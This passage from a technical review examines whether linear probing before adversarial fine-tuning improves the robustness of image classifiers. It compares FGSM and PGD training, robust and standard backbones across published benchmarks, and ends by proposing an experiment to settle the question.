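Averaged over the four combinations, the recipe beat the better of the FGSM and PGD end-to-end fine-tuning runs at each budget, by 23.64 points at 4/255 and 11.70 at 8/255. Using FGSM instead of PGD in both stages lowered accuracy by 0.08 and 1.22 points, respectively. Zhao and Bagchi report that this made training 4.2 times faster, though the minutes in their table give 4.1. The all-FGSM recipe took less than half the 397 minutes of end-to-end fine-tuning with PGD, so on this dataset the extra stage need not make training slower than the usual method.

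Probing with a weaker attack did no visible harm. FGSM probing followed by PGD fine-tuning scored highest at both budgets, but only by about a point, and these were single runs with the best epoch chosen on test images. Attack strength mattered slightly more in fine-tuning, where PGD scored one to two points higher than FGSM at 8/255.

On Stanford Dogs, however, single-stage methods reached these accuracies in less time than the two-stage recipe. At 4/255, an FGSM probe with no second stage took 69 minutes and reached 68.99%, more than three points above every combination in the table. At 8/255, updating only the additive constants (Bias) from a random head roughly matched the two-stage results, reaching 35.86% in 98 minutes with FGSM and 37.18% in 381 minutes with PGD.

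FGSM training could in principle produce networks that only appear robust when tested with PGD. When Zhao and Bagchi ran AutoAttack on their single-stage networks for Stanford Dogs, FGSM training trailed PGD training by an average of 0.1 points at 4/255 and 0.5 points at 8/255. They report only PGD-10 accuracy for the two-stage networks and did not include a clean probe. On Caltech-256, a clean probe takes 43 minutes, an FGSM probe 140 and a PGD probe 719. It remains unclear whether an FGSM probe is worth the extra time over a clean one.

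### Harder probes without pixel attacks

Another way to improve the first stage is to make the probe's task harder without attacking the image. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, start from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label, such as a texture or background. If such features give the head a low loss, training puts little weight on more complex ones. The backbone's gradient passes through the head's weights, so fine-tuning then does little to develop those complex features.

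One experiment measured reliance on a shortcut by pairing each CIFAR-10 image with a handwritten digit. The CIFAR-10 image determined the label, but the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training pairs. The test pairs combined STL-10 photographs with random digits. At 95% correlation, test accuracy was 60% after fine-tuning alone, 79% after probing alone and 84% after both. At 100%, it was 27%, 77% and 75%, in the same order. A probed model relies on the digit far less than a fine-tuned one, but fine-tuning after probing increases that reliance again when the digit predicts the label almost perfectly.

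Trivedi and colleagues changed the probe in three ways:

- Virtual adversarial training (VAT) shifts the feature vector in the direction that most changes the predictions and penalises the change.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbation shifts the feature vector to make the head as uncertain as possible, then trains on the result.
- A "soup" trains several sparse heads together and averages their weights.

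All three work on the features, so they avoid the compute-heavy passes through the backbone that a pixel attack needs. On the image pairs, each raised accuracy by at least two points over a plain probe followed by fine-tuning.

Results on real tasks were mixed. The table gives percentage accuracy, first on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and then under a weak ten-step PGD attack.

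| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | Plain probe, then fine-tuning | VAT probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 / 2.3 | 69.2 / 0.2 | 74.4 / 0.3 |
| DomainNet | 51.9 / 41.6 | 63.4 / 19.3 | 64.7 / 19.4 |
| Living-17 | 70.1 / 15.6 | 74.3 / 21.4 | 74.3 / 22.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the VAT probe recovered the corruption accuracy that plain probing had lost. The features stayed about as close to the pretrained ones as with a plain probe, so less distortion cannot explain the gain. The VAT probe barely changed adversarial accuracy on any dataset, and on two of the three, adversarial accuracy was much higher without probing. Trivedi and colleagues fine-tuned standard backbones on clean images, so their results do not rule out a benefit from a VAT probe before adversarial fine-tuning.

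### Clean images in both stages

The early version of the recipe by Shafahi and colleagues showed that probing cannot replace adversarial images in the second stage. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the robust Swin-B from a random head on clean CIFAR-10 images, its PGD-10 accuracy was 0.9%, compared with 59.1% after adversarial fine-tuning.

Nern and colleagues tested whether probing the head first prevents this loss when both stages use clean images. With a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and PGD at 8/255, probing alone kept the most robust accuracy on all three new tasks. On two of them, probing followed by fine-tuning had robust accuracy close to that of fine-tuning alone. On CIFAR-10, the worst perturbation moved the features by an average distance of 0.98 with the frozen backbone, 8.93 after fine-tuning alone and 6.44 after probing and fine-tuning. Probing first therefore reduced the loss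 of robust features but did not prevent it.

Their robust ImageNet backbone behaved differently. Against perturbations of only 1/255, probing followed by fine-tuning was the most robust method on all three tasks, and probing alone was the least robust. Two of the tasks used small images enlarged to many times their original size. The frozen features were very sensitive on these images, and clean fine-tuning made them less sensitive. A backbone's robustness may not extend to images unlike its pretraining data, and when it doesn't, even clean fine-tuning can improve robustness.

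*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) uses the same recipe as a baseline for robustness to image corruptions. It trains backbones on corrupted images, adapts them to new datasets with clean images only, and tests them on a mixture of clean images and four unfamiliar corruptions. Averaged over three architectures, probing before fine-tuning raised accuracy from 21.5% to 24.0% in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with small pictures. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 50.5%. The frozen CIFAR-10 features supported only 17% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so fine-tuning started from a poor head. Probing first also lowered accuracy on clean images in both cases, by 6.7 and 3.9 points. These tests involved no adversary, so they measure how well clean fine-tuning preserves tolerance of noise and blur, which is much easier to keep than resistance to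 PGD.

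## Does the recipe work from a standard backbone?

A brief literature search found no direct test of whether the recipe works from a standard backbone, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. Such a test would train a head on a frozen standard backbone, fine-tune all the weights adversarially from that head, and compare the result with the same fine-tuning from a random head. The existing evidence covers each stage separately. Training only the head adversarially on a frozen standard backbone gives almost no robustness, while adversarially fine-tuning all the weights of the same backbone works well on CIFAR-10 and less well on smaller datasets.

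The closest image experiments used clean images in both stages. Kumar and colleagues ran theirs on standard backbones, and Nern and colleagues used robust ones. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) studies the same question for text, testing the hypothesis that a random head makes a fine-tuned language model easier to attack. It fits a logistic regression to the frozen features of the language model RoBERTa, copies the regression's weights into the final layer, fine-tunes the whole model in the ordinary way and then attacks it.

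### Adversarial probing on its own

Hua and colleagues compared adversarial probing with end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning on standard and robust versions of two architectures. They also tested a ViT from CLIP to see whether pretraining on far more data could replace robust pretraining. The table gives clean accuracy, then PGD-10 accuracy at 8/255, both in per cent.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, end to end | Caltech-256, probe | Caltech-256, end to end |
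|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, standard | 52.99 / 0.21 | 87.91 / 50.45 | 53.80 / 0.50 | 52.82 / 25.91 |
| ViT, CLIP | 74.88 / 0.00 | 78.53 / 45.26 | 26.06 / 0.54 | 37.16 / 5.29 |
| ViT, robust | 84.42 / 35.81 | 89.32 / 51.62 | 79.35 / 48.22 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
| Swin, standard | 42.13 / 1.62 | 87.54 / 51.79 | 25.92 / 0.60 | 62.71 / 34.77 |
| Swin, robust | 84.16 / 37.30 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.35 / 49.13 |

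No linear probe on a standard or CLIP backbone reached 2% accuracy under PGD attack, so the attack could turn nearly every correct answer into a wrong one. A network that always gave the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

 

A probe can lower its adversarial loss and still have almost no robust accuracy, so these scores do not show that the probes failed to train. An all-zero head gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, so its loss is ln 10, about 2.3, on every image, attacked or not. If training raises the correct class to 0.4 on attacked images, the loss falls, but the prediction is still wrong if another class gets 0.5.

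In the earlier two-feature example, adversarial probing would have worked on the fragile backbone. Its features were $0.78x_1 + 2.22x_2$ and $x_2$, so the head $(1.28, -2.85)$ cancels the dependence on $x_2$ and lowers the worst-case error from 0.90 to 0.30, the same as with the original backbone. A real backbone has hundreds of features to combine, yet adversarial probing found no robust combination. Either small perturbations can shift nearly all the features that separate the classes, or the stable features carry too little information about the class.

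CLIP's CIFAR-10 probe had the best clean accuracy of the three non-robust probes but no robust accuracy. When fine-tuned end to end, CLIP was less robust than the standard ViT on both datasets. Ngnawé and colleagues also found CLIP less robust on Caltech-256 at 8/255 when they fine-tuned from randomly initialized heads. Accuracy under PGD with self-adjusting steps was 7.3% for a CLIP ViT and 19.5% for a standard one. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture, it was 28.4% with CLIP pretraining and 34.0% with standard pretraining.

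Training a small module instead of the whole backbone also works poorly without robust pretraining. On Caltech-256, none of the parameter-efficient methods that Hua and colleagues tried reached 20% PGD-10 accuracy from a standard backbone. Some runs seem to have produced a network that gives the same output for every image. For example, bias tuning on the standard Swin scored 1.44% on both clean and attacked images. LoRA reached 47.7% PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from either standard backbone, close to full fine-tuning, but about 1% or less on Caltech-256.

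Poor tuning may explain some of these collapses. Hua and colleagues list one chosen learning rate and weight decay per method and dataset, with no separate values for standard backbones. Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the probes' failures, because the probes failed in the same way on both architectures and both datasets.

### Is robust pretraining a precondition?

Robust pretraining is not always necessary for end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning, although Hua and colleagues conclude that adversarial transfer learning needs a robust pretrained model. Ngnawé and colleagues quote a similar claim from the TWINS paper, that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness". On CIFAR-10, however, the standard ViT was only 1.2 points of PGD-10 accuracy behind the robust one, and the standard Swin was 7.3 points behind. On Caltech-256, the gaps were 10.8 and 14.4 points.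 CIFAR-10 has almost 90 times as many training images per class, which may give a standard backbone enough data to learn robust features during fine-tuning.

The training schedule also matters. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a standard Swin on FGVC-Aircraft at 4/255 and raised its clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% by increasing the attack strength gradually. A robust Swin trained at a fixed strength reached 74.0%. Robust pretraining was therefore unnecessary for learning this task under adversarial training, but it still gave much higher accuracy under attack, at 56.5% against 32.0% for the standard backbone.

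*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 backbones, five of them robust, on six small datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. It uses two adversarial losses and three training protocols: linear probing for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and full fine-tuning for 50 epochs. This makes 1,440 configurations, all trained with an attack budget of 4/255. Heuillet and colleagues ran the three protocols separately and never fine-tuned from a probed head.

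They tested each network in five ways: on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under AutoAttack with three measures of perturbation size. For each protocol, they then ranked the 80 combinations of backbone and loss by Borda score, which gives a combination points for every other combination it beats on each dataset and test.

The top eight backbones for linear probing were all robust, as were the top four for 5 epochs of full fine-tuning. With 50 epochs, the top eight were all standard, and the best robust backbone ranked ninth. These rankings support robust pretraining when training is short or changes only the head, but they don't support requiring it in general.

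A probe can rank high without being a useful classifier. EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, came tenth with one of the losses, although its accuracies over the 30 combinations of dataset and test added up to only 0.54, while random guessing would give about 0.55. It probably ranked so high because many other standard probes did worse than guessing under attack, as the probes in Hua and colleagues' experiments did.

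The ranking for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning has a different problem, because all eight leading backbones were pretrained on more data than ImageNet-1k, while the robust ones were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. Five architectures allow a fairer comparison, since the benchmark includes a standard and a robust version of each, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The next table gives their average accuracy over all datasets and tests, in per cent, with the standard version first. The results are for ordinary adversarial training, the loss used in the two-stage recipe.

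| Architecture | Probe, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 5.7 / 30.4 | 13.0 / 12.7 | 28.0 / 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.9 / 21.5 | 3.2 / 25.8 | 47.3 / 35.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 9.6 / 9.4 | 10.7 / 3.2 | 48.0 / 45.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.6 / 20.6 | 5.2 / 22.0 | 26.3 / 39.3 |
| ViT-B | 9.8 / 4.8 | 9.1 / 4.7 | 37.7 / 25.8 |
| Average | 8.7 / 17.4 | 8.2 / 13.7 | 37.5 / 36.7 |

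Robust pretraining doubled the average accuracy of the probes but barely changed the average after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the robust version scored clearly higher on two architectures and clearly lower on two others. The scores also combine results on clean and attacked images, so a standard backbone could make up for weaker robustness with higher clean accuracy. It could also fail completely on aircraft and cars, as many standard backbones did in Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments, and make up the difference on easier datasets.

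The low scores for probing and 5-epoch fine-tuning are partly due to how little training these networks received. Heuillet and colleagues used batches of 1,042 images, so an epoch contained one to seven weight updates, and five epochs contained at most about 35. They also gave each configuration the same computing time for tuning, so large networks got fewer trials. Their robust ViT-B probe averaged under 5%, even with clean images included, whereas Hua and colleagues' robust ViT-B probe reached 79% clean accuracy on Caltech-256.

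In the benchmark's full fine-tuning runs, Heuillet and colleagues tuned separate learning rates for the head and the backbone, so a randomly initialized head could learn quickly while the backbone changed slowly. This may have given standard backbones some of the protection that probing is supposed to provide. They did not compare this setup with a single shared rate, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

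### Does a failed probe make a bad starting head?

Ngnawé and colleagues extend the argument about robust pretraining, writing that adversarial probing on a standard backbone fails dramatically and "therefore does not provide a good initialization". They attribute this reasoning to Hua and colleagues, who call robust pretraining necessary but never fine-tuned from the failed heads.

The inference is sound if the probe is meant to pass on robustness from pretraining, because a standard backbone has almost none.

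An adversarially probed head may also fail to protect the features. When an attack succeeds, the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the error for that class is at least one half. Attacks on the standard ViT succeed for 99.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. A random head with small weights gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the error is about 0.9. Adversarial probing could therefore remove less than half of the error that drives the backbone's first updates, whereas a good probe on clean data can remove nearly all of it.

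A clean probe might even increase the error. Clean training doesn't limit the probe's confidence on attacked images, so an attack could make it almost certain of a wrong class. The error vector would then have a length of about 1.41, compared with 0.95 for the nearly uniform predictions of a random head. A clean probe's larger weights would also make the backbone's gradient larger. Unless the learning rate is much lower, the first adversarial updates could do more damage than those from a random head. The collapse after an abrupt switch from clean to adversarial training is consistent with this explanation, although in that experiment the backbone had also changed during the clean epochs.

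A head with no robustness can still contain useful information about the classes. The adversarially probed head on the standard ViT reached 53.8% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, a point more than end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning. Random guessing among the 257 classes would give about 0.4%. Fine-tuning from this head would start with features already matched to classes, whereas a random head has to learn that match while the backbone is changing.

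A probe can also be a useful starting point for fine-tuning even when it performs poorly on its own. On CIFAR-10, the robust Swin's adversarial probe did far worse than end-to-end fine-tuning, but fine-tuning from the probe's head did better than either. That probe had 37% robust accuracy, so the result does not show what would happen with a head that had almost none.

Another advantage of adversarial probing over clean probing as a first stage is that it limits the adversarial loss at the start of fine-tuning. A well-trained adversarial probe should have no higher adversarial loss on its training images than an all-zero head, which ignores the input and is always an available solution. A random head starts at about that loss or slightly above it. A clean probe has no such limit, but its larger weights could reduce how far the features need to move, so either kind of probe could be the better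 first stage for a standard backbone.

Probing is unlikely to solve the whole problem, because fine-tuning has to change fragile features whichever head it starts from. Probing might still prevent the additional damage that a random head causes. Nobody has measured that damage under an adversarial loss, so the failed adversarial probes don't show whether a clean probe would help.

### An experiment that would settle it

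A decisive experiment would vary only the starting head. Swin-B is convenient for this because both standard and robust versions are public and several groups have published results for it. Running the experiment on the robust version would check the setup, since probing first is already known to help there.

Caltech-256 and FGVC-Aircraft would be a useful pair of datasets for testing linear probing. At 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues obtained 57.2% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from a standard Swin with a random head, but only 4.8% on FGVC-Aircraft. Tests on the two datasets could therefore show whether probing lowers robust accuracy when a random head already works, and whether it raises it when a random head fails.

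Five starting conditions would separate the main explanations:

| Starting head | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Random, same learning rate as the backbone | The usual baseline |
| Random, higher learning rate for the head | Tests whether a fast-learning head makes probing unnecessary |
| Clean probe | Tests whether a fitted head protects standard features |
| Clean probe, rescaled to the size of the random head | Separates the direction of the head's weights from their size |
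| Adversarial probe | Tests the inference that a failed probe is a bad start |

The experiment should test every condition at the same backbone learning rates, including very low ones, and report the results for all of them. Otherwise, the effect of smaller backbone updates could be mistaken for an effect of the head. The experiment also needs at least three random seeds to distinguish small gains from chance, and it should use validation images to choose the epoch.

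The comparison should also control for training time. In their ImageNet experiments, Kumar and colleagues matched compute by giving each stage half as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning. That would work poorly here because standard backbones can take a long time to start learning under attack. It would be better to keep the second stage at full length and give the random-head runs extra epochs. Matching a clean probe would require only two or three more epochs, but matching an adversarial probe would require nearly twice as many.

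The main outcomes would be clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at the training budget. The delay before learning would need a new definition, because a clean probe should already exceed the 5% clean accuracy threshold that Ngnawé and colleagues used. It could instead be the number of epochs until the adversarial validation loss falls clearly below the loss of a uniform prediction, which is about 4.6 for FGVC-Aircraft's 100 classes and 5.5 for Caltech-256's 257.

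Measuring the features would help explain any difference in accuracy. Tomihari and Sato tracked feature changes, the size of the head, and the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the separation between classes with the spread within them. In their text experiments, probing first gave a lower ratio than fine-tuning alone on data from the training distribution, but a higher one on shifted data. A study of adversarial fine-tuning would need to take these measurements separately on clean and attacked images, starting from the first few updates.

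The experiment is feasible on one machine with four H100 GPUs. Two backbones, two datasets, five starting conditions and four learning rates require 80 fine-tuning runs with a single seed. Running two more seeds at the best learning rate for each combination of backbone, dataset and starting condition adds 40. Ngnawé and colleagues report between 15 minutes and an hour per run on this hardware, so the 120 runs would take between 30 and 120 hours, plus the time for probing and AutoAttack.

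If the clean probe improved results on the standard backbone at the same learning rates, and clean features changed less, that would be good evidence that the probe prevents distortion. If a faster-learning random head did equally well, practitioners could skip the separate probing stage. If neither probe helped the standard backbone but both helped the robust one, the recipe would require robust pretraining, even though end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning can work without it.
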